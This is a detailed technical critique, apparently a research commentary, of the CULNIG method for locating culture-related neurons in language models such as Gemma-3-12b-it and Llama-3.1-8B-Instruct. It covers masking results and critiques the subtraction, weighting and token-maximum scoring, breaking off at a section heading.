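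They are unlikely to be mainly name detectors, because the control contains no country name and subtraction should leave name detectors in place. But CountryRC is also a multiple-choice test, so neurons that handle instructions and letters can score highly on it too. Most of the 1,660 were probably neurons of this sort, which the control is supposed to remove. In some other models, CountryRC removes a larger share of the candidates left after subtraction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, it removes about 710 of 4,980.

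### Neurons for a single culture

CULNIG can also identify culture-specific neurons, which support knowledge of one country. For Iran, for example, it computes the subtracted score using only the Iranian questions and their controls. It keeps the top 0.3% of all neurons, without separate thresholds for MLPs and attention, then removes any that score in the top 1% on the CountryRC problems about Iran.

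Many of the remaining neurons may be just as useful for other countries. CULNIG therefore compares each neuron's score for Iran with its scores for all 16 countries, using a z-score:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the neuron's subtracted score for Iran, μ is its mean over the 16 countries and σ is its standard deviation. CULNIG removes the neuron if z is below 0.5, a cutoff Yamamoto and colleagues chose in a preliminary experiment. A neuron with a score of 0.80 for Iran, a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20 has a z-score of 2.5, so CULNIG keeps it. If its score for Iran were 0.35, its z-score would be 0.25 and CULNIG would remove it.

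In Gemma-3-12b-it, about 3,390 neurons pass the 0.3% threshold for each of the eight countries that Yamamoto and colleagues examined. After both filters, between 2,101 (South Korea) and 3,041 (the USA) remain. The filters remove a much larger share in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving between 345 (the UK) and 782 (Indonesia) of about 1,970 candidates.

"Specific" is a fairly loose term here, because the same neuron could count as specific to several cultures. If a neuron's scores followed a bell curve across the 16 countries, about five would have a z-score above 0.5.

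Yamamoto and colleagues also expect this step to remove task-format neurons that remain after the subtraction, since these should be about equally useful for every country. But it may miss some, because the z-score divides by the neuron's own standard deviation. Suppose a format neuron has a subtracted score of 0.51 for Indonesia, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.01 across countries. Its z-score for Indonesia is 1, so it passes as an Indonesian neuron despite scoring almost the same for every country. Something like this may have happened in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where masking the Indonesian neurons lowered accuracy for every culture. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that these neurons help the model understand the task.

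## What masking shows about the selected neurons

If the neurons that CULNIG selects carry cultural knowledge, setting them to zero should lower a model's scores on cultural questions and do little harm to its other scores. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this on six open models by masking the culture-general neurons in each. For comparison, they also masked the same number of randomly chosen neurons, ten times per model.

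Four of the benchmarks are about culture. The first consists of the BLEnD questions on the three topics held out for testing. CulturalBench has four-option questions about 45 countries. NormAd has descriptions of everyday scenes, each with a question about whether someone's behaviour is acceptable in a given country. In WorldValuesBench, the model predicts how people in a country answered a survey about their values, with partial credit for near misses.

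The other three are general benchmarks that mostly don't require cultural knowledge. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday matters. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The table compares Gemma-3-12b-it, the model they used to choose the thresholds, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the general benchmarks suffered most.

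| Benchmark | Chance | Gemma, unmasked | Gemma, random masked | Gemma, culture masked | Llama, unmasked | Llama, random masked | Llama, culture masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 25.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 37.9 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 32.2 |
| CulturalBench | 25.0 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 36.9 |
| NormAd | 33.3 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 43.9 | 37.7 |
| WorldValuesBench | 49.9 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 61.6 | 51.7 |
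| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 72.8 | 52.0 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 72.8 | 64.4 | 55.8 | 48.6 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 73.9 | 70.5 | 69.4 |

In Gemma-3-12b-it, masking 8,087 neurons, about 0.7% of the total, lowered the BLEnD score by 26 points and the CulturalBench score by 16. The CommonsenseQA score fell by less than 5 points, and the MRPC score did not fall. Masking random neurons changed every score by a point or less.

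The masked models also seem to have kept the answer format. BLEnD accuracy was between 32% and 40% in all six, above the 25% expected from guessing and far above the near-zero scores in Onami's experiments. Every masked model also got at least 96% right on the CountryRC problems that Yamamoto and colleagues had set aside for testing, which also have four options. A model that could no longer follow an instruction or match an option to its label would fail these problems too. But CULNIG removes the neurons that score highest on CountryRC from its set, so this result is better evidence about the finished set than about the content-free control.

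### How far the random baseline goes

Yamamoto and colleagues call a drop significant only if it clearly exceeds both the average drop over the ten random sets and the drop from one set picked from those ten. By this standard, scores fell significantly on BLEnD in all six models, on CulturalBench and NormAd in five, and on WorldValuesBench in three. In Phi-4 and Falcon3-10B-Instruct, the WorldValuesBench score rose slightly. The evidence is therefore much stronger for cultural knowledge than for cultural values. CommonsenseQA scores also fell significantly in five models, though usually by much less than BLEnD scores.

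Gemma-3-27b-it's results are the hardest to interpret. Masking its culture neurons lowered CulturalBench from 81.3% to 69.8%, but the random sets averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so the drop wasn't significant. One random set could account for most of this spread, since the standard deviation would be about 7 points if nine sets did no harm and the tenth lowered the score by 22 points. Qin and colleagues found three critical neurons in a DeepSeek model that ruined the model only when masked together. A random set with under 1% of the neurons would almost never include all three, so the cause here was probably something else.

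Masking selected neurons may hurt a task much more than masking random ones even if the selected neurons aren't specific to that task, since they may matter just as much for every other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found this problem with whole attention heads and MLPs. Removing the ones that mattered most for a task usually hurt more than removing random ones of the same number and type, but removing those found for a different task hurt nearly as much. Sets of individual neurons were far more specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more, on average, than removing another task's. CULNIG's results on the general benchmarks are therefore as important as its random baseline for judging whether its neurons are specific.

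Most of the selected neurons in Gemma-3-12b-it are also concentrated in the MLPs of early and middle layers. The MLP in layer 13 alone contains 785 of them, about 5% of its neurons, whereas a random draw from the whole model would take about 1%. Unless the random sets are spread across layers in the same way, some of the damage could come from masking so many neurons in a few layers. This is less likely to be the main cause, because such damage should also lower Gemma's scores on general benchmarks, and those fell only slightly.

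### Broader damage in Llama

Masking the selected neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's CommonsenseQA accuracy from 76.7% to 52.0%, and random masking accounts for only about 4 of those 25 points. This drop doesn't fit the summary for the ICLR conference, where Yamamoto and colleagues describe the effects on general benchmarks as negligible and give the scores of Gemma-3-12b-it as an example.

Masking the selected neurons lowered Llama's QNLI score by 16 points, but this is weaker evidence. Random masking lowered it by 9 points, with a standard deviation of 6 between draws, and the difference wasn't significant. Masking seems to hurt Llama more than most of the other models, whichever neurons are removed.

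Yamamoto and colleagues point out that CommonsenseQA includes some cultural questions, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. These questions might explain the losses of 4 to 8 points, relative to random masking, in four of the models, but they can hardly explain the loss of 21 points in Llama, which answered the same questions.

A failure to handle the format is also an unlikely explanation, since the masked Llama still got 96% on CountryRC. The model probably lost general knowledge, or some ability that it needs for harder questions but not for finding a country's name in a short passage.

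An experiment on a closely related model also suggests that Llama models rely on neurons with broad roles. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) masked neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been found with ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems without answer options, so some of the ARC neurons must do more than handle answer letters. Masking neurons found with GSM8K had little effect on ARC accuracy.

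CULNIG's combination of subtraction and masking may add to the problem. A neuron with several functions stays in the set if enough of its score depends on the question, and masking then removes all of its functions. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) argue in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that individual neurons often mix cultural knowledge with responses to particular words. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into more interpretable features. They found features that stayed the same across paraphrases and task formats, and removing these features lowered performance selectively on cultural tasks.

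### CULNIG without the control

None of these results isolates the effect of the content-free control, so Yamamoto and colleagues reran CULNIG on Gemma-3-12b-it and ranked the neurons by their scores on the full prompts alone.

| Neurons masked | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 64.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 78.0 |
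| Selected with the control | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 |
| Selected without the control | 6,494 | 39.7 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 70.1 | 67.5 | 78.3 |

Masking either set of neurons lowered BLEnD and CulturalBench scores by similar amounts, but CommonsenseQA and QNLI scores both ended about 5 points higher when the masked set had been selected with the control. On CommonsenseQA, the control cut the loss by about half, from 9.6 points to 4.6. The CommonsenseQA difference is more reliable than the QNLI one, because the standard deviation across random draws was only 0.6 points for CommonsenseQA but 4.8 for QNLI, almost as large as the QNLI difference.

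Performance on MRPC hardly changed in either case, so MRPC seems to be a poor test for side effects. Its stability in the main experiment is therefore weaker evidence against side effects than it appears.

The sets differ in size. This can't explain the result, since the smaller set did more general damage, but it does make the cultural scores harder to compare. If the set selected without the control had also contained 8,087 neurons, it might have lowered the BLEnD score further.

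Both runs used the CountryRC filter, which probably removed many format neurons in the run without the control. The control might have made a bigger difference if neither run had used the filter. The experiment also covers only one model, so we don't know whether the control would help as much in Llama, where the side effects are worst.

Yamamoto and colleagues plotted the scores of the highest-scoring, middle and lowest-scoring neurons that remained after both filters in Gemma-3-12b-it. They used only questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.5. Each neuron had a positive score on 20% to 30% of these questions, and its highest scores came from various topics and countries. A neuron that handles the instruction or the letters should help with most questions, so these three look more like neurons for particular concepts. However, three neurons out of 8,087 are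 too few to estimate how many format neurons are left.

### Short answers in local languages

BLEnD also has short-answer questions, which the model answers in its own words. A neuron that only matches options to letters should not affect these answers. Yamamoto and colleagues asked each country's questions in that country's language, 13 languages in all, and counted a response as correct if it contained any of the answers that people from that country had given.

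The last two columns below show how much accuracy the models lost relative to random masking, adjusted for guessing so that the two formats can be compared. The loss is a percentage of the accuracy above 25% for multiple choice, and of the whole score for short answers, where guessing rarely helps.

| Model | Short answers, unmasked | Random masked | Culture masked | Lost on short answers | Lost on multiple choice |
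|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 51.1 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 13% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 57.7 | 56.3 | 47.0 | 17% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.7 | 46.3 | 36.0 | 22% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.9 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 48% | 78% |
| Phi-4 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 36.0 | 25% | 74% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 28.4 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 13% | 68% |

All six models did worse on short answers with their culture neurons masked than with random neurons masked. At least some of the selected neurons must therefore do more than handle multiple-choice questions. But the losses were much smaller than on multiple choice, and in Gemma-3-12b-it only about a fifth as large.

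One possible reason is that many of the selected neurons help the model compare options, which it doesn't need to do for a short answer. The scoring may also matter. The wrong options in BLEnD's multiple-choice version are answers from other countries, so the model must tell countries apart. A short answer such as "fruit" could be correct for several countries, so the model could still be scored correct after losing what distinguishes them. The change of language may also matter, because CULNIG used English questions to find the neurons.

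Models may also use different neurons to recall the same fact in different tasks. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports experiments that located the neurons and attention heads behind a fact separately for each task, such as multiple choice or filling in a blank. Of the neurons found for a fact in either of two tasks, on average only 5% were found in both. In the largest model, removing the components for one fact in one task lowered performance there by 10% to 93%, while performance on the same fact in other tasks changed by at most 2%. If cultural facts work this way, a neuron could carry real knowledge and still matter only for multiple choice. The small loss on short answers would then not mean that the other neurons only serve the format.

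The largest loss, in Llama, is the hardest to attribute to culture because Llama also lost a great deal on CommonsenseQA. Yamamoto and colleagues had no short-answer test on other subjects, so they could not check whether Llama had become worse at writing short answers in general.

### Masking more neurons

The results could also depend on how many neurons CULNIG selects. Yamamoto and colleagues raised the MLP threshold in Gemma-3-12b-it from 1% to 2% and then to 3%, which increased the number of masked neurons from 8,087 to 15,426 and then 22,770. Masking the first 8,087 lowered the BLEnD score by 26 points and the CommonsenseQA score by less than 5. Masking the next 14,683 lowered BLEnD by only 2.6 more points, but lowered CommonsenseQA by another 6 and QNLI by another 8. Raising the attention threshold from 0.2% to 0.6% changed every score by about a point or less.

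Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the additional neurons have no specific role in culture. The scores support this, with two reservations. BLEnD was already at 38%, only 13 points above chance, so it could not fall much further. CulturalBench, which could fall further, lost another 6.5 points, about as much as the general benchmarks did.

Some of the additional damage may also come simply from masking more neurons. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), masking a small set of selected neurons in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct hurt performance on the task used to select them but left ARC accuracy largely intact. Masking sets at least three times as large lowered ARC accuracy substantially, whether the neurons were selected or random. The threshold probably differs between models, and a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would show whether 1% of its MLP neurons is already too many to mask.

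### Neurons selected for one country

Masking neurons selected for a single country provides a comparison that the culture-general test lacks. Questions about other countries have the same format, so masking neurons that serve only the format should lower accuracy about equally for all countries.

Yamamoto and colleagues masked the culture-specific neurons for eight countries, one country at a time, and ranked BLEnD's 16 cultures by how much accuracy the models lost on each, with 1 for the largest loss. The country whose neurons they masked always had the top average rank across the six models. That average was 1.00 for China and South Korea, 1.17 for Indonesia, Mexico and the UK, and 3.50 for Iran, the weakest case. It would be about 8.5 if the neurons had no connection to the country. The pattern was much less clear on NormAd.

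Yamamoto and colleagues also found that masking one culture's neurons tends to hurt performance on related cultures. When they masked the Mexican neurons, the second most affected culture was Spain, with an average rank of 3.83 (lower ranks mean larger effects). The pattern is less convincing for Asia, since masking the Chinese neurons affected Spain (3.67) far more than South Korea (10.83).

Ranks don't show how much accuracy each culture lost, however. Masking Llama's Indonesian neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy for every culture, and Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that these neurons help with the task itself. Yet Indonesia's average rank of 1.17 over six models means it ranked first or second in every model, including Llama. Masking a country's neurons can therefore hurt that country most and still lower accuracy for the others. Yamamoto and colleagues mention several such cases.

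A more informative measure is the drop in score for the target culture minus the average drop for the others, which *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* reports for questions about images. With the best selection method, masking a culture's neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the score by 5.5 points for that culture and 0.6 for the others. With another method, masking neurons in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B lowered both scores by 4.4 points, so those neurons weren't specific to a culture. The models had to write out the text of the chosen option, so the neurons that match options to letters probably had little effect on either result.

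Whether culture-general neurons exist is also in dispute. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the CAPE method, reports no culture neurons common to all the cultures studied. CAPE selects neurons that are active much more often for some cultures than for others, so it would probably miss a neuron that supports all of them. When Yamamoto and colleagues applied CAPE to Gemma-3-12b-it, masking the selected neurons hardly changed scores on BLEnD, CulturalBench or NormAd. They suspect that most of these neurons respond to a text's language rather than its cultural content. But the original CAPE experiments used the version of Gemma without instruction tuning and measured how well it predicted cultural texts rather than how well it answered questions.

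## What the subtraction assumes, and where it can fail

The subtracted score measures cultural knowledge alone, as Yamamoto and colleagues intend, only if four premises hold:

1. Task-format neurons do the same work in both prompts.
2. Knowledge neurons do nothing in the control.
3. A neuron's contributions to format and to knowledge add up to its total score.
4. Scores from the two prompts are on the same scale.

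If all four premises hold, a neuron that contributes F through the format and K through knowledge scores F + K on the full prompts and F on the controls, so the subtraction leaves exactly K. This is unlikely to hold exactly for a million neurons. Small errors do little harm as long as the ranking stays roughly right, but errors that rank format neurons above knowledge neurons matter. Premise 2 depends on what the model knows about the answer options, which remain in the control, and it raises separate problems.

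### Guessing is a different task

The control prompts leave out the question, so the model can only guess. Neurons that help parse a question or compare a recalled fact with each option then have nothing to work on, and they score close to zero on the controls. They score high on the full prompts, so they keep nearly all of their score after subtraction and look like knowledge neurons. But they don't store anything about Britain, and they would be just as useful for a question about chemistry.

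Neurons that bind an option to its letter still function in the control, but they can score poorly there because CULNIG most likely scores the original answer rather than the model's guess. Suppose a binding neuron adds 0.10 to the probability of whichever letter the model has chosen. On a full prompt that the model answers correctly, the neuron scores 0.10. If the model's guesses in the controls are spread evenly over the four letters, only a quarter of them match the original answer, and the neuron scores about zero on the rest. Its average control score is then about 0.025, so subtracting it leaves about 0.075, three quarters of the full-prompt score.

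One of CULNIG's experiments suggests that format neurons survive the content-free control in some models. Yamamoto and colleagues kept that control but left out the CountryRC filter, masked the selected neurons, and tested the models on held-out CountryRC problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to 0.13% in Phi-4, while the other four models stayed above 98%.

They take this as evidence that the filter removes neurons that respond to country names. But a model that had lost only the names could still guess, so near-zero accuracy most likely means that the models had stopped giving usable answers, as on PIQA. Some of the neurons that the subtraction did not remove must therefore have been needed for the answer format, or for writing any sensible text.

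Deleting the question removes the parsing and matching steps from the control prompt, and computing the scores more carefully can't correct for this. A control with a question on another subject would keep those steps in both prompts.

### Pure insertion

Brain researchers faced a similar problem long before anyone scored neurons in language models. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders estimated how long a mental step takes by timing people on two tasks, only one of which required that step, and taking the difference. In early brain-imaging studies, researchers similarly added a process to a task, subtracted the brain activity measured during the simpler task, and attributed the remaining activity to the added process. This method is called cognitive subtraction.

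In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price describe this attribution as their "first misconception". It relies on pure insertion, the assumption that one can add a process without changing the existing ones or triggering others. CULNIG's control relies on the same assumption, with the question as the added part.

Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, tested pure insertion with a factorial design, which varies two factors independently and measures every combination. People saw either objects or colours, and either just viewed them or named them. Recognising an object activates the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain. If pure insertion held, the extra activity for objects would be the same in both tasks, and this difference would be zero:

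interaction = (objects − colours when naming) − (objects − colours when viewing)

Retrieving an object's name strongly changed the region's response to objects, even though name retrieval alone did not activate the region. Subtracting one naming task from another would therefore have given a different result for object recognition than subtracting one viewing task from another.

Multiple-choice answers seem likely to have interactions of this kind, because the model has to choose the right option and write its letter. Suppose the probability of the correct letter is the chance of choosing the correct option multiplied by the chance of writing the chosen option's letter. Suppose also that a format neuron raises the latter from 0.50 to 0.90, whether or not the prompt contains a question.

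| Prompt | Chance of choosing the correct option | Correct letter with the neuron | Correct letter without it | Neuron's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Control | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The neuron has the same function in both prompts and carries no knowledge, so premises 1 and 2 both hold. Subtraction still only lowers its score from 0.36 to 0.26, because helping to write the right letter adds more to the score when the model knows which option is right.

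In this example, the combined effect of removing two neurons also isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a knowledge neuron raises the chance of choosing the correct option from 0.30 to 0.90 on the full prompt. Removing it lowers the probability of the correct letter by 0.54, and removing the format neuron lowers it by 0.36. Those drops sum to 0.90, more than the model's starting probability of 0.81, but removing both neurons lowers the probability by 0.66.

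In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare such cases to an AND gate, where the result requires both parts. In an OR gate, either part is enough, so removing one has little effect. They describe backup attention heads that become active when researchers disable another head, and cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Similarly, *Modules and brain mapping* describes patients who could still read after damage to one of three brain regions, and another with damage to all three who read poorly. A knowledge neuron with a good backup could get a low score on the full prompts, and no control prompt would raise it.

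Some measurements in language models look more additive than these examples. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen MLP neurons up and down by as much as 2 and recorded the probability of the correct word. In six of seven models, the plot of probability against shift was close to a straight line for at least 92% of neurons. In the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was only 65%.

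They then shifted up to 4,096 neurons at once in BERT and Llama2-7B, and predicted the result by adding up the estimated effects of the individual neurons. The predictions became less accurate with more neurons, but their correlation with the actual changes stayed at 0.7 or above. But the neurons were chosen at random and the shifts were no larger than 0.5, which is a much easier test than setting 8,087 high-scoring neurons to zero.

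These results also concern different neurons on the same prompt, while CULNIG compares the same neuron on two prompts. A neuron's line could be perfectly straight on both prompts but much steeper when the question is present, as it is for the format neuron in the table.

### What a factorial design would add

Brain researchers responded to the failure of pure insertion by measuring interactions directly. By 2011, Friston and Price's research unit had used only designs with at least two factors for nearly a decade. Subtraction is still used, though. A recent primer, *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, calls it a useful starting point and recommends using several different control conditions to be more confident that an activation is specific.

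A factorial design for culture neurons could score each neuron on cultural and non-cultural questions, once with lettered options and once with open-ended answers. The scores below are invented.

| Neuron | Cultural, letters | Other, letters | Cultural, own words | Other, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With lettered options, both neurons score 0.40 higher on cultural questions, so testing that format alone would not distinguish them. Neuron A has the same advantage when the model writes its own answer, so its contribution to answering cultural questions doesn't depend on the format. Neuron B's advantage almost disappears in that case. Neuron B may help compare cultural options, or it may hold knowledge that the model uses only in multiple-choice tasks.

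Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, points out that even a factorial design can mislead if the measure is nonlinear. Probability is a nonlinear function of logits, the raw scores a language model gives every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. With only two possible answers, the probability of one is an S-shaped function of the difference between their logits.

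Suppose this difference is −3, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.05. Two neurons each add 1 to the difference. Either one alone raises the probability to 0.12, a gain of 0.07, but together they raise it to 0.27, a gain of 0.22. The neurons therefore interact when we measure probability but not when we measure logits.

The opposite mistake is to infer two separate processes from additive effects. Henson shows that two factors can have perfectly additive effects on one measure even when a single process handles both. The suggested remedy is to use more than one measure, because some patterns across two measures can't come from a single process if each measure always rises or always falls as that process's output increases. For neurons, this would at least mean checking whether an interaction in probabilities also appears in logits.

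### How the probability changes the scores

Nonlinearity also affects premise 4, since the model usually gives the correct letter a much higher probability when the prompt includes the question. The following cases analyze CULNIG's published formulas using invented numbers and don't describe measured neurons.

CULNIG multiplies each prompt's score by the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a format neuron has a raw score of 0.02 with and without the question, and the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 on the full prompt and 0.3 on the control. The neuron's subtracted score is

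0.9 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.018 − 0.006 = 0.012

A knowledge neuron with a raw score of 0.01 on the full prompt and zero on the control gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The format neuron ranks above it, even though the format neuron's raw score is the same with and without the question.

This bias grows with the neuron's raw score, so it favours the strong format neurons that the control is supposed to remove. We can correct it by weighting both prompts by the probability on the full prompt. The format neuron then gets 0.018 − 0.018 = 0, and the knowledge neuron keeps its 0.009.

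Softmax causes a further problem, because the raw score itself depends on how likely the letters already are. Take a neuron with activation a that adds w × a to the logit of every option letter and nothing to any other token. Write P(C) for the probability of the correct letter and L for the total probability of all four letters. When we raise the logit of C itself, P(C) changes at the rate P(C) × (1 − P(C)). When we raise the logit of another letter j, it changes at the rate −P(C) × P(j). Adding these up over the four letters gives the gradient:

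∂P(C)/∂a = w × P(C) × (1 − L)

The neuron can raise P(C) only by taking probability from tokens that aren't option letters, which have a total probability of 1 − L. The neuron's raw score is a times this gradient. The table shows the scores for w × a = 1, with three possible controls.

| Prompt | P(C) | L | Raw score | Weighted by P(C) | Left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.0098 | |
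| Control, letters as likely overall | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.0018 | 0.0080 |
| Control, letters less likely | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.0090 | 0.0008 |
| Control, letters much less likely | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | −0.0027 |

The score left after subtraction can therefore be positive or negative, even though the neuron has the same effect on the logits every time. It is positive if the model is still as likely to write an answer letter but no longer favours C. It is negative if removing the question makes the model much more likely to write something else, such as a remark that there is no question.

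The leftover is small in this example. A neuron that added the same amount to the logit of C alone, and only when the question was present, would have a subtracted score of 0.147, about 18 times the largest leftover in the table. Unequal weights are probably the bigger problem for most format neurons, but a format neuron with a very strong effect on the letters could still rank high because of softmax.

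Softmax also works against CULNIG's aim of giving confident correct answers more weight. For a neuron that raises only the logit of C, the gradient is proportional to P(C) × (1 − P(C)), and the weighted score to P(C)² × (1 − P(C)). The score peaks when P(C) is two thirds. At 0.99 it is only a fifteenth of its value at 0.70, so the model's most confident answers contribute very little.

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same general point about probabilities, that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that probabilities can hide parts of a model that push down particular wrong options, because a probability already near zero can barely fall further. Some cultural knowledge may work this way, for example by ruling out a food that British children don't eat.

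### The highest score over all tokens

CULNIG uses a neuron's highest score at any token. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) does the same for bias neurons, to capture the part of the input that triggers bias most strongly. But when one prompt's score is subtracted from another's, the two maxima can come from different tokens.

Suppose a neuron contributes 0.06 at the word "snack", where it helps recall what children eat, and 0.05 at the last token, where it helps write a letter. Its highest score is 0.06 on the full prompt and 0.05 on the control, so before weighting the subtraction leaves only 0.01 of a contribution to knowledge worth 0.06. In general, if the two contributions occur at different tokens, the result is

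max(F, K) − F

The subtraction returns zero unless K is larger than F. A neuron that contributes a lot to knowledge and slightly more to the format would therefore appear to contribute nothing to knowledge. If CULNIG summed the scores of all tokens instead, the subtraction would return K.

The full prompt is also longer than the control, so random fluctuations have more chances to produce a high score. Suppose a neuron has nothing to do with the answer, and its token scores are independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the highest of 50 such scores is 0.0225 and the highest of 60 is 0.0232. If the control has 50 tokens and the question adds ten, the neuron gains an average of 0.0007 per prompt before weighting. Averaging over thousands of prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the longer prompt always has the higher expected maximum.

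Length alone has a modest effect, but unequal weights make noise a much bigger problem. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 as the weights, the neuron's expected subtracted score is 0.7 × 0.0232 − 0.3 × 0.0225, or about 0.0095. If both prompts had 50 tokens, it would still be 0.0090, so nearly all of it comes from the weights. The expected subtracted score is larger for neurons with noisier scores.

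But real scores don't seem to behave like independent noise. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron in Gemma-3-12b-it had a positive score on only 29% of the questions that Yamamoto and colleagues plotted. If its sign varied at random from token to token, the maximum over dozens of tokens would almost always be positive. So either a neuron's scores within one prompt must tend to share a sign, or many of them must be too small to register. Either way, extra tokens probably matter less than in the example.

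The obvious alternative to the maximum is the mean, which Yamamoto and colleagues tried in Gemma-3-12b-it while leaving the rest of CULNIG unchanged.

| Score over tokens | Neurons masked | BLEnD | CulturalBench | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0 | 64.22 | 78.08 | 64.08 | 79.71 |
| Maximum | 8,087 | 37.93 | 62.00 | 58.46 | 75.10 |
| Mean | 8,151 | 59.50 | 75.75 | 64.27 | 79.20 |

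Masking the neurons selected with the mean lowered the BLEnD score by less than 5 points, compared with 26 for the maximum. Those neurons were mainly in the very early and very late MLP layers, whereas the neurons selected with the maximum were mostly in early to middle layers. A third version, which multiplied each neuron's input weights by their gradients, did little better than the mean, with a BLEnD score of 56.54 after masking.

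To explain this, the many tokens unrelated to culture must add noise or cancel out the contribution at the tokens that matter. For example, a neuron that scores 0.08 at "UK" and −0.01 at each of eight other tokens has a maximum of 0.08 and a sum of zero. Diluting the mean isn't enough, because the mean ranks neurons in the same order as the sum on any one prompt, and tokens with a score of zero don't change the sum.

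In theory, the sum should guide masking better than the maximum, because masking sets a neuron to zero at every token, and the first-order estimate of that effect is the sum of the neuron's scores over all tokens. In practice, the maximum works much better, which suggests that this estimate becomes unreliable when masking sets thousands of neurons to zero at once. The result also means the maximum may show how strongly a neuron is involved in an answer more than how much it helps overall.

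The mean wouldn't remove the effect of prompt length either. If a format neuron's scores add up to 3.0 in both prompts, its mean is 0.060 over 50 tokens and 0.050 over 60, so the subtraction would make it look slightly harmful to knowledge. The maximum does find neurons that matter for cultural questions, so CULNIG can't simply drop it despite its faults.

### Possible repairs

Some of these problems have remedies that need little extra computation, although Yamamoto and colleagues didn't test them. Using the same weight for a full prompt and its control requires no extra runs of the model, because CULNIG already computes both probabilities.

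Replacing the question with filler of the same length, rather than deleting it, would give noise the same number of chances to affect the scores in both prompts and keep the options at the same positions. But the filler needs to be neutral, and "N/A" was not when it replaced both texts in QNLI. Random words might activate neurons that respond to nonsense, which would wrongly lower those neurons' subtracted scores. Testing several kinds of filler would show how much the ranking depends on the choice. None of them would give the model a fact to recall and match, so filler does little to support premise 1.

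A larger change would be to score neurons by their effect on a logit difference, such as the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the three wrong ones. A neuron that raises the logits of all four letters equally scores zero on every prompt, even without a control. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit difference most, partly because it cancels out anything that raises the logits of all the possible answers.

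The choice of measure can change what researchers find. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda copied MLP outputs between runs of GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name looked much more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit differences. A list of culture neurons based on logit differences might therefore be quite different from CULNIG's.

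Logit differences can mislead too, because they also rise when a wrong answer becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damaging a model can produce this effect if the model starts out preferring a wrong answer, because damage tends to even out the probabilities. In the control, the model will often prefer a letter other than the original answer, so the individual logits are worth checking as well.

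A logit difference also doesn't solve the problem with binding neurons. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit of whichever letter the model chooses. On a full prompt where the model correctly chooses C, the neuron's score is 1. If the model guesses A in the control, the neuron raises one of the three wrong letters and scores −1/3, so subtracting the control increases its total to 4/3. If the guesses are spread evenly over the letters, its control scores average zero, and it keeps its whole score.

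Scoring each control for the letter the model rates most likely would avoid this, because the binding neuron would then score 1 in both prompts and cancel out. But if the model favors "fruit" because it has learned something about what children eat, this version of the control would subtract that knowledge too.

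## Knowledge that remains in the answer options

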